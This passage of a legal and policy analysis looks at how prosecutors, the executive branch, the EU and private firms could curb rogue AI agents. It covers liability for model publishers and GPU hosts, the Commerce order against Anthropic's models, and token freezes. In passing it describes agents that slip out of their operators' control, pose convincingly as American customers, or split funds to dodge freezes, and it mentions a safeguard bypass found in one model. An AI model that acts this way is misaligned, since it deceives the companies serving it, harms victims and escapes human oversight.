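Recent Supreme Court decisions favour developers. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the Islamic State used their platforms and failing to remove the group. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), it rejected Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had aided illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew to be suspect. Both were civil cases, but the Court drew on criminal law to decide them.

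Rogue agents add a difficulty that Storm's prosecutors did not have. To convict an accomplice, the government must show that somebody committed the main crime, and when a program has no responsible operator, there is no person with a guilty mind behind its acts. A conspiracy also needs at least two people who agree. Federal law does punish someone who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if he had done it himself. That would cover a person who launched an agent to rob a bank, but not a publisher who had never heard of the agent. Prosecutors would have a much easier case if a human hacker had used the model, as in the South Korean attacks.

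Dutch law may be stricter. The court that convicted Pertsev found that he "consciously accepted the significant chance" that ether deposited in Tornado Cash came from crime, according to Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*. That standard falls well short of wanting to help criminals, and it might worry a developer whose own tests showed that hackers would find its model very useful. But an appeals court has yet to review it, and Pertsev's case differs in that the stolen money passed through a service he had helped to run.

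### A laboratory that publishes and leaves

Suppose six researchers publish a 30-billion-parameter model in March, along with a report showing that it can break into poorly defended computers. They run no service, earn nothing and close their laboratory in April. In September, an unknown person uses the model to run an agent and loses control of it. The agent shuts down a hospital's computers.

A prosecution would probably fail. The researchers knew that somebody might misuse the model, but they did not know about this agent and did not intend to help it. If the hospital's lawyer wrote to them in October, they could truthfully reply that they had no way to stop the agent. Storm gave a similar answer to a lawyer for BitMart, an exchange trying to recover stolen funds. Prosecutors called his answer a lie because, in their view, he still controlled the service as a whole even though he could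 not change the pools.

The result could be different if the researchers had removed the model's safeguards at the request of a ransomware gang, or advertised it on a hacking forum as a tool for extortion. In the Samourai case, prosecutors used social media posts implying that the service could help Russian oligarchs evade sanctions. Private messages and boastful posts would probably matter more to a jury than the model's test scores.

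### A host that keeps serving after notice

Now suppose a company runs the same model on its own processors and sells access to it. On May 1 a security firm sends it a list of 40 accounts, with logs showing that rogue agents are using them to break into other businesses. The company's engineers check the logs and confirm this. Each account pays $250 a week, so the managers decide to do nothing, and by the end of June the company has earned more than $80,000 from the 40 accounts.

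Everything the prosecutors relied on against Storm is also present here. The host charges fees, maintains the service and received a specific warning, and its own machines produce every answer the agents receive, much as the relayers carried out Tornado Cash's withdrawals. It could also have closed the 40 accounts without affecting anyone else. A charge of aiding a crime would be realistic if a person is behind the agents. If no person is behind them, a court would have to decide whether there was any crime to aid, and the host might escape liability on that point alone.

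A vague warning, such as an email saying "criminals use your service", would count for much less, because it resembles what the companies knew in *Taamneh*. But managers could not protect themselves by deleting the list unread, because courts treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge of them. A site that only offers the weights for download has a better defence than a host that runs the model, since removing the file would not stop an agent that already has a copy.

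A dispute over a bitcoin mixing service raises a similar question about notice. In November 2026 the investigator ZachXBT pointed out that North Korea was the biggest user of the service, whose operator goes by Kruw (Torpey 2026, *North Korea's Favorite Bitcoin Mixer Criticized for Not Blocking Stolen Funds*). The money allegedly included some of the $387.5 million stolen from the exchange Bitget in September. Kruw coordinates the mixes but does not hold the coins, so Galeotti's promise might rule out a charge of transmitting criminal money, though not a sanctions charge if prosecutors could prove intent. GPU hosts could learn from how prosecutors treat a coordinator who has been publicly warned like this.

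### Lawsuits and new offences

Victims could sue a developer for negligence without proving any intention to help. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused their loss. Some American judges use a rule of thumb from a 1947 case about a drifting barge: a precaution is reasonable if its cost is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm, or

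B < P × L

Suppose a $150,000 safety test would have revealed a 1% chance of $40 million in damage and led the laboratory to fix the model. The expected harm is $400,000, more than the test costs, so skipping the test looks negligent.

The hospital would still struggle to win. The laboratory would blame the unknown person who started the agent, and courts are often reluctant to make one stranger compensate another for purely financial losses. The laboratory may also have no money to pay damages. A large company that published weights would be a more attractive defendant, and the Justice Department's policy would not protect it, because private plaintiffs do not need a prosecutor's approval to sue.

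Congress could remove some of these obstacles. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others. The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under product-liability rules. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so a new criminal offence could not apply to the release that caused the incident.

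The easiest offence to pass would be knowingly continuing to provide services to a rogue agent after an official notice. It would give prosecutors someone to charge even when no human directed the agent, and a host could comply by closing the accounts named in the notice. The whole open-weight coalition would oppose a crime of releasing a dangerous model, and jurors would have to decide how dangerous a model must be for its release to be criminal.

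Prosecution would be slow under either existing law or a new offence. Prosecutors charged Storm 17 months after the Axie Infinity theft and convicted him two years after that. But a letter from a US attorney could reach a host the day after an incident, and most companies would close 40 accounts rather than test the legal theory in court.

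## Would the president act before Congress?

The president would almost certainly act before Congress, because an agency can send a letter without a vote. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter that took two of the most capable AI models offline worldwide within hours. No judge had approved the letter, and the public did not see its text for four days.

The president can act quickly, but most of the president's powers apply only when a foreign person, company or interest is involved. None of them clearly allows the government to make an American GPU host check the identity of its American customers.

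### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

1. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration, according to Tech Policy Press.

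2. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The licence requirement covered even the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Unable to tell which users were foreign, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone.

3. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, but only for Mythos.

4. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Fable was back the next day.

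The two sides disagree about whether the order was necessary. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

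Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software vulnerabilities, and every model tested could exploit the one vulnerability that Fable had exploited. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order cut off access to a capability that people could still get elsewhere, including from a Chinese developer that the letter did not bind.

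To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some new models, quick warnings about serious weaknesses, and computing power for its tests. The administration therefore got much of what its June 2 order had asked developers to provide voluntarily.

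### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It had already sent such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The letters take effect immediately, with no public comment period.

The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce can impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It can also require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person.

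It is also doubtful that anything was exported. The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, and users only sent questions and received answers.

The government's best argument starts from the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If access to a model is a release, letting a French student in Boston query it is an export to France. Officials could add that a foreign laboratory can extract some of the technology by training its own model on the answers. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer is itself controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use something like attack software.

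The arguments against this are stronger. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and the House passed the Remote Access Security Act because it thought the power to control remote access was missing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model through its answers should make sharing those answers a release. The essay also points out that the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

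No court settled the question, so Commerce can try the same theory again. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

If using a model remotely counts as an export, using a rented GPU remotely may count as one too. The Commerce Department could then order a hosting company to stop serving foreigners unless it has a licence. But the order would not cover an American customer, or an AI agent that had convincingly posed as one.

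### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers payments better than export controls do. But the Supreme Court limited the act in February 2026, ruling 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the president's power to "regulate" imports under it does not include the power to impose tariffs. President Trump had imposed the first tariffs under the act about a year earlier, and he announced replacements under a different law on the day of the ruling.

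The ruling doesn't affect sanctions, because the act expressly lets the president block property and prohibit transactions. The Treasury could still freeze a foreign GPU host's assets or forbid Americans to pay it. But the president could hardly use the act to charge a fee on every agent payment or GPU-hour.

Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices also relied on the principle that a president can't claim a power of great economic importance unless Congress has clearly granted it. Cloud companies would cite this principle if the president used the act to impose identity checks on the whole industry. They would have a weaker case against the 2021 order on foreign customers, since it deals with foreign hackers and does not raise money.

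The act's exemption for "information or informational materials" matters mostly for weights. The Treasury has traditionally read it as protecting works that already exist, not works made to order. On that reading, a published weights file has a better claim to protection than a hosted model's answers, which don't exist until somebody asks a question. Renting out a processor is a service, and the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services.

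### Powers over industry and foreign technology

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials and services, and require American companies to put defence orders first and provide information about their industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to require AI developers to report their safety tests. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use.

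After an incident, the president could use the Defense Production Act to collect information from GPU hosts or reserve processors for investigators, though the Stored Communications Act might still protect customers' names. Banning rentals to unidentified customers would require a very broad reading of the Defense Production Act, because its main purpose is to get things made and delivered. Most of the act also lapses unless Congress renews it every few years.

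A 2019 executive order lets Commerce prohibit Americans from using information technology supplied by companies controlled by a foreign adversary. In June 2024 Commerce used the resulting rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. A similar order could cover a Chinese cloud host, and perhaps a Chinese company's paid access to its models. Downloaded weights would be harder to cover because the 2019 order rests on IEEPA and is subject to the same exemption.

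### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

On February 27 and March 3, 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government had not previously applied this label to an American company. It invoked two statutes, which Anthropic challenged in separate lawsuits on March 9, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

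| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in California | Preliminary ruling for Anthropic |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refuses to suspend the other designation |
| August 27 | Federal district court in California | Rules the designation illegal |
| September 25 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upholds the other designation, 2–1 |

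Both rulings can stand because the courts applied different statutes, but the judges also disagreed about the facts. Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Huamani's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

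On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still pending in November.

A designation controls what the government and its contractors buy. Trump and Hegseth had gone further by ordering all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banning defence contractors from any business with the company. But when the law firm Wiley published *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the administration had issued no government-wide instructions for carrying out Trump's February 27 directive. The government could threaten a large cloud company with the same designation, but a small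 GPU host with no federal business would have little to lose.

### What the powers cover

| Power | Compute rental | Agent payments | Open weights | American customers and firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Chips, yes; renting them, disputed | No | Before publication, perhaps | Bind American suppliers, but only when they serve foreigners |
| IEEPA | If the host or customer is foreign | If there is a foreign interest | Probably exempt | Must obey sanctions, but are hard to target themselves |
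| Defense Production Act | Information and priority for defence work | Perhaps information | Perhaps safety-test results | Yes |
| Rules on foreign technology | Hosts controlled by an adversary | Perhaps an adversary's payment software | Doubtful | Can be barred from using the product |
| Supply-chain designation | Government purchases only | Government purchases only | Government purchases only | Yes, as suppliers to the government |

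Suppose a rogue agent runs on a Meta model, rents a GPU in Ohio and earns its money from American customers. Export controls wouldn't apply because there is no foreign recipient, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) wouldn't apply because there is no foreign interest to block. Police could probably get a warrant and seize the machine within a day or two, but the president would have no obvious power to make every other host in the country look for copies of the agent.

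If the host were in Singapore and kept serving the agent after a warning, the Treasury could sanction the host. That would still take time, since the fastest mixer sanction came 44 days after the theft that preceded it.

### How long does Congress take?

Congress can act quickly after a disaster, but it usually doesn't.

| Event | Early executive response | Law |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Asset freezes within two weeks | USA PATRIOT Act, 45 days |
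| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Guarantee for money-market funds, 4 days | Bank rescue, 18 days; Dodd-Frank Act, 674 days |
| Colonial Pipeline attack, May 2021 | Reporting order for pipelines, about 3 weeks | Cyber-incident reporting law, 312 days |
| OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | White House Accord, which is voluntary, 70 days | None of the frontier bills after 137 days |

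How fast Congress acts depends on the circumstances, as its response to the 2008 financial crisis shows. It approved $700 billion to rescue the financial system in less than three weeks because markets were collapsing, but took almost two years to write new rules for banks, which lobbyists could fight line by line. A law requiring identity checks for GPU customers looks much more like the bank rules, unless an agent is still causing damage while Congress debates it.

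A second incident can do more than the first to get a law passed. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Congress was still arguing over accounting reform the following June, when the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law 35 days later. Bills written in response to the July 2026 incidents may similarly be ready if a worse one occurs.

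### Committees and must-pass bills

No single committee could write a law on compute, payments and model weights. In the House, Foreign Affairs handles export controls and emergency economic powers, Financial Services handles banks and stablecoins, and Energy and Commerce handles most technology regulation. The Judiciary Committee would expect a say on criminal offences and on access to customers' records. The AI Kill Switch Act went to a fifth committee, Homeland Security.

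The Senate's division of committee work is a bit more convenient, because its Banking Committee handles both export controls and financial regulation. A senator could therefore put a rule on foreign GPU customers and one on stablecoin payments in a single bill before that committee. Restrictions on open-weight models would probably go to the Commerce Committee.

Sponsors can get around some of this by attaching a measure to a bill that Congress has to pass. The cyber-incident law of 2022 was part of a government spending bill. Annual defence bills included the Corporate Transparency Act and the Export Control Reform Act, the statute that Commerce later used against Anthropic. A short provision that is already drafted has the best chance, since party leaders have little time to settle new disputes.

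But opponents need to persuade only a few negotiators to drop a provision from the defence bill. In December 2025, negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act after Nvidia lobbied against the act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Timing may also be a problem, because if an incident happened in February, the next defence bill would probably not pass until December.

### Which route lasts longer?

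A law is much harder to remove than an executive action. Title III has lasted 25 years, and the Corporate Transparency Act remains law even though the Treasury has exempted every American company. Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months. The controls on Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days, though they achieved much of what the administration wanted in that time.

Congress can rarely stop an emergency measure. It can vote to end a national emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, so opponents normally need two-thirds of both houses. Companies therefore depend on the courts or on the president reversing the decision. The tariff case took about a year and the Tornado Cash case more than two, so a company that loses most of its customers in a month may go out of business before it wins in court.

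### Would officials punish their opponents?

The government's treatment of Anthropic gives other companies some reason to worry. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to models with comparable abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Two months later, Lin found retaliation in the supply-chain case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that other firms could now be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

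The June order also has a more innocent explanation. According to DW, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI did so. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic had refused a comparable request, so officials resorted to an order. That would make political revenge less likely to be the whole explanation, but a company's treatment would still have depended on how it answered an informal request that was not based on any published standard.

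*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the government in the Pentagon case on the ground that a supplier of critical technology should not keep control over its lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker one for telling every defence contractor to stop dealing with the company.

Secret letters make the suspicion worse because outsiders cannot compare cases. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested that Commerce publish what the threat was and how a company could resolve it, but added that Commerce may have only one-off letters to use unless the government accepts broader safety rules.

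Defenders of executive action can argue that nobody else could act in time. If a family of rogue agents doubled every week, one agent would become about 86 in 45 days, the time between the September 11 attacks and the enactment of the Patriot Act, which was exceptionally fast for Congress. If the president issued an order after three days, there would be only one or two.

This is a strong argument for letting the executive act first, but it doesn't justify acting without standards. Congress could write the emergency power in advance, with a short time limit and quick review by a judge, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do. Anthropic itself said on the day of the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. Until Congress creates one, officials will probably stretch existing powers, and the companies with the worst relations with the White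 House will be most at risk.

### What could the EU do?

The European Union has clearer power over models, though its power over almost everything else is slower to use. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer for not complying, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard before a fine, so the process would probably take longer than the Commerce Department's letter, but officials would not have to argue that a chatbot's answer counts as an export.

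On payments, Europe already has some of the rules that FinCEN abandoned. Since December 2024, crypto exchanges have had to collect details of the sender and recipient for transfers of any size. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-hosted wallet, the exchange must also check whether the customer controls that wallet. The European Banking Authority can temporarily restrict a stablecoin that threatens the market or its investors, but a few agents spending a few hundred euros a week would hardly create such a threat.

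Compute rental is the EU's weak point because EU law doesn't generally require cloud providers to identify their customers, and sanctions on a foreign host would need the agreement of all 27 governments. The governments can adopt some emergency economic measures by qualified majority without the European Parliament, as they did during the 2022 energy crisis. But they wrote that power mainly for shortages, so using it to impose identity checks would invite the same complaint that Anthropic's customer made in June.

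## Could companies cut off rogue agents without a new law?

Companies can act faster than the president because they don't need a law to stop serving a customer. Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, exchanges can block accounts, cloud hosts can switch off machines, and model hubs such as Hugging Face can remove files. Their terms of service usually allow this. Amazon's cloud agreement, for example, lets it immediately suspend a customer whose activity poses a security risk to others.

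### How a token freeze works

Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation, according to Weeks and Kharif (2026), in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*. Both run on smart contracts that include a blacklist, which only the issuer can edit. Suppose a rogue agent has $300 of USDC in its own wallet:

1. Somebody tells Circle the wallet's address.
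2. Circle sends the smart contract a signed instruction to add that address to the blacklist.
3. The agent tries to pay a GPU host. The contract checks the blacklist and rejects the transfer.

After an issuer freezes an agent's tokens, the agent still has its keys and can spend any other tokens at the same address. Daodu (2026) warns in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that an issuer can also freeze an innocent person's wallet if stolen tokens pass through it.

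The second step can be slow. Tether needs several approvals to freeze funds, and the first can be visible on the blockchain before the last arrives, which warns anyone watching. By May 2025, thieves had moved an estimated $78 million of USDT during such gaps.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers linked to North Korea stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest crypto exchange. They took most of it in about 20 minutes, starting just after 4 p.m. New York time. Chowdhary's *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (2026) reports that the security researcher Taylor Monahan contacted Tether at 4:38. According to TRM Labs figures in Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later.

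Both companies later froze more. By November 3, Binance counted about $2.85 billion as frozen or intercepted, or 45% of what the hackers took. But they still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer. (There are exceptions. The council that can make emergency changes to Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, froze about $19 million of ether.)

The courts became involved later. Three weeks after the theft, Unchained's *Abu Dhabi Ruling Gives Binance a Legal Path to Reclaim Billions* (2026) reported that 18 companies had to keep the stolen tokens locked until a hearing on December 1. Thompson's *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (2026) reported that the Justice Department then asked a federal court to give the government ownership of $1.1 billion of the USDC.

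This was not a rogue AI incident. The hackers used Binance's internal AI tool to get in, but Binance has not established that a model planned or carried out the theft on its own. The theft does show that issuers can freeze tokens within the hour when the amount stolen is enormous and someone has the addresses. An agent with $300 would attract much less attention, and it could split the money among 50 wallets.

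### Two issuers, two policies

| | Tether | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reasons for a freeze | Police requests, US sanctions, its own analysis | Court orders and sanctions |
| Addresses frozen, 2023–2025 | 7,268 | 372 |
| Value frozen, 2023–2025 | $3.29 billion | $109 million |
| Frozen after the Binance theft | More than $1.5 billion | About $1.1 billion |

The totals for 2023–2025 come from *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* by AMLBot, which traces crypto payments. It puts the difference at about 30 times for both addresses and value, but for addresses the difference is closer to 20 times. FXStreet (2026) reported that Tether had frozen $4.4 billion in total by April 2026, after it froze $344 million with the Treasury's sanctions office and US police.

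That same month, Circle's caution let thieves escape with a large sum. On April 1 hackers took about $285 million from Drift, a crypto trading service. They used Circle's own transfer system to move roughly 232 million USDC from one blockchain to another, according to ForkLog's *ZachXBT Criticizes Circle for Delays in Freezing $420 Million*. The transfers took several hours on an American working day. Unchained cited a researcher who said the attacker had held USDC for one to three hours before converting it. Circle could have frozen much of the USDC if it had moved at October's speed.

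Jeremy Allaire, Circle's chief executive, defended the decision by saying that Circle freezes wallets at the direction of police or courts, and that a company choosing for itself when to intervene would face a "moral quandary", according to Bankless' *Circle CEO Defends Much-Critiqued Response to Drift Hack*. New York prosecutors described a stricter policy, telling senators in January that Circle had refused police requests that came without a court order, ICIJ reported. Circle's terms let it freeze USDC that it decides "in its sole discretion" may be tied to illegal activity, according to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets*.

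Allaire has a point about discretion. Weeks and Kharif report complaints that Tether is inconsistent, sometimes letting suspicious tokens go and sometimes holding them indefinitely, and customers say it may charge a fee to return them. But waiting for a judge is nearly useless against transfers that take seconds. Circle itself seems to have accepted this in October, when it acted on requests from Binance and the US government.

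### What the GENIUS Act requires

From January 2027, the GENIUS Act will require stablecoin issuers to obey a "lawful order" and to have the technical ability to do so. US Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 27* defines this as a final and valid order, from a court or an authorised federal agency, to seize, freeze or burn (destroy) stablecoins or to prevent their transfer. An issuer therefore can't give up control of its own program, as Tornado Cash's developers did.

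An issuer has a duty to obey lawful orders, but a phone call from the FBI would not count as one. The duty also doesn't require the issuer to look for stolen tokens or act before an order arrives, so it probably would not have stopped the Drift thieves. Sanctions would rarely apply to a rogue agent with no foreign connection, so prosecutors would need to get a warrant from a judge, which might take a day.

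The duty also covers foreign issuers whose coins trade in the United States, according to a Senate Banking Committee summary published before the bill passed. O'Donoghue reports in *Foreign stablecoins face new US compliance hurdle under GENIUS Act proposal* that the Treasury has proposed rules to implement this and is considering whether trading platforms should check that a coin's program can actually seize, freeze and burn coins.

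### WikiLeaks in 2010

The best-known case of companies cutting somebody off together is that of WikiLeaks, which began publishing secret American diplomatic cables alongside several newspapers on November 28, 2010.

| Date in 2010 | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| December 1 | Amazon | Stopped hosting the site |
| December 2 | EveryDNS | Stopped directing visitors to wikileaks.org |
| December 3 | PayPal | Closed the account that took donations |
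| December 6 | Mastercard | Moved to block payments |
| December 7 | Visa | Suspended payments |

Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, chair of the Homeland Security Committee, had contacted Amazon the day before it acted. Amazon denied that it was responding to the government and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms by publishing material it did not own. A PayPal executive mentioned a State Department letter that called the publication illegal, although the department had sent it to WikiLeaks, not PayPal.

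In January 2011 the Treasury said it did not have the evidence to put WikiLeaks or its founder, Julian Assange, under sanctions. By then, private companies had already imposed restrictions quite similar to sanctions, in nine days and without a hearing or a court ruling against WikiLeaks. The remedy did not come until April 2013, and only in Iceland, where the Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to process donations again.

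WikiLeaks survived anyway. It had a new web address within hours, and supporters put up more than a thousand copies of the site in about a week. The payment blockade hurt it much more. WikiLeaks said it lost 95% of its revenue as a result, and in October 2011 it stopped publishing for several weeks to raise money.

A rogue agent would probably find hosting harder to replace than WikiLeaks did. Any cheap server can hold a website, but an agent running a capable model needs a GPU, which volunteers are less likely to offer. Model weights, like the cables WikiLeaks published, can keep circulating after a host removes them. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an offensive message board, but people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times.

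Hosts in the United States also have a strong legal position when they cut off customers. Amazon suspended the social network Parler within days of the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service. Parler was offline for about five weeks. A small company could lose its servers just as suddenly if a host wrongly flagged its agent as dangerous, and it might not survive five weeks offline.

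### When officials press companies to act

The Constitution limits what officials can do to get companies to cut off rogue agents. After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA). According to the NRA, she also told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups.

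In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, violated the First Amendment. An official may try to persuade a company, but may not threaten it in order to punish someone else's speech. Judges consider how the official worded the request, whether she has power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. Lieberman's staff could probably still call Amazon today, but a regulator who offered leniency in return would risk violating the First Amendment.

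The ruling would matter little if the FBI asked a host to switch off a machine that was attacking hospitals, because that request has nothing to do with anyone's opinions. It could protect Hugging Face if an official pressured it to delete a model, since publishing weights may be speech, but that protection is limited. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

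Politics also limits companies' freedom to cut off customers. Conservatives and crypto companies have complained for years about "debanking", meaning that banks close the accounts of lawful customers whom they or their regulators dislike. In 2022 and 2023, for example, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) asked roughly two dozen banks to pause or hold off on crypto business. In August 2025 President Trump signed an order against debanking that told regulators to stop treating a customer's bad reputation as a risk in itself, and to look for banks that had refused customers over their politics, religion or lawful business.

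A bank could still close an account that a rogue agent was using, because the order allows decisions based on objective evidence about a particular customer. Refusing every company that builds AI agents would be much riskier. The order covers only financial firms, so cloud hosts and model hubs are freer to overreact.

### What companies did after the incidents of 2026

Cloud companies, payment firms and model hubs did little. No large cloud host is known to have announced stricter sign-up checks or a policy on rogue agents. The card industry's work on agents has mostly been about ordinary shopping. Hugging Face is not known to have removed either of the Chinese models that the South Korean attacker used.

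One reason is that there was nobody to cut off. OpenAI could stop its own agents, and the accounts those agents misused belonged to victims. Developers made the larger changes, such as OpenAI's pause in training and the audits companies accepted under the White House Accord.

In June, Amazon reported the weakness in Claude Fable 5's safeguards to the administration. As Anthropic's supplier and investor, Amazon had a lot to lose by cutting off service. Hosts would find it easier to drop a customer who pays $250 a week.

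Companies could also warn each other. The Stored Communications Act limits what hosts can tell the government about their customers, but it does not stop them from sharing basic account records with other companies. A shared list of accounts linked to rogue agents would need no new law, although someone would have to correct its mistakes.

### Would voluntary action prevent a law?

Voluntary action can make a law unnecessary, or at least remove the pressure for one. In 1994, Lieberman and another senator proposed a federal commission to oversee video game ratings. The industry set up its own ratings board that year, and Congress dropped the idea. The board covered most games that parents were likely to buy, and the senators could claim success.

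Removing models from hubs could work the same way. If Hugging Face took down a model within a day of a serious incident, existing copies would remain, but politicians could say that somebody had acted and would avoid a lawsuit over whether weights are speech.

By contrast, Tether and Circle were freezing tokens years before Congress required issuers to be able to. By then the requirement cost the big issuers almost nothing, and it applied to their competitors too. Banks' compliance programmes became a legal requirement in 2001 in much the same way. A voluntary practice tends to become the basis for a law when the largest firms already follow it but others don't, or when one of the largest publicly fails to, as Circle did in April.

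Companies may also want protection from lawsuits, which only Congress can give them. Circle asked for it after the Drift theft. Without it, an issuer risks being sued if it freezes the wrong wallet, but has a good defence if it waits for a court order. Congress could let issuers freeze tokens on credible evidence for, say, 72 hours. Issuers would then release the tokens unless a judge extended the freeze. A similar rule could protect hosts that suspend a suspected rogue agent.

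This would probably pass more easily than an identity check, because the companies would lobby for it. They would be less keen on a duty to act. Crypto companies were still asking Washington for looser rules within days of the Binance theft, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Lobbies for Looser Rules as Stolen Billions Disappear* (2026). The most likely compromise after an incident is a law that protects companies when they cut off an agent voluntarily and punishes them only for ignoring an official notice.

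## Would the activity move abroad or to unregulated markets?

A rogue agent that loses its host, wallet or model can look for a replacement that American rules don't reach. Opponents of restrictions often predict this, and some activity nearly always moves. How much moves, and how burdensome the move is, varies a lot between payments, compute and model weights. The best data is on payments, mostly from the case of one Russian crypto exchange.

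### How Garantex became Grinex

OFAC put the exchange Garantex under sanctions on April 5, 2022, about six months after Suex. Garantex stayed open for almost three more years. In its indictment of two executives, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) said that Garantex had processed at least $96 billion in crypto since April 2019. The people behind it also had time to prepare for a shutdown:

1. Grinex, its successor, registered in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024, according to TRM Labs' *Sanctioned Russian Exchange Grinex and Kyrgyzstani Exchange TokenSpot Hit* (2026). In January, Garantex wallets began moving money into A7A5, a new stablecoin backed by roubles.

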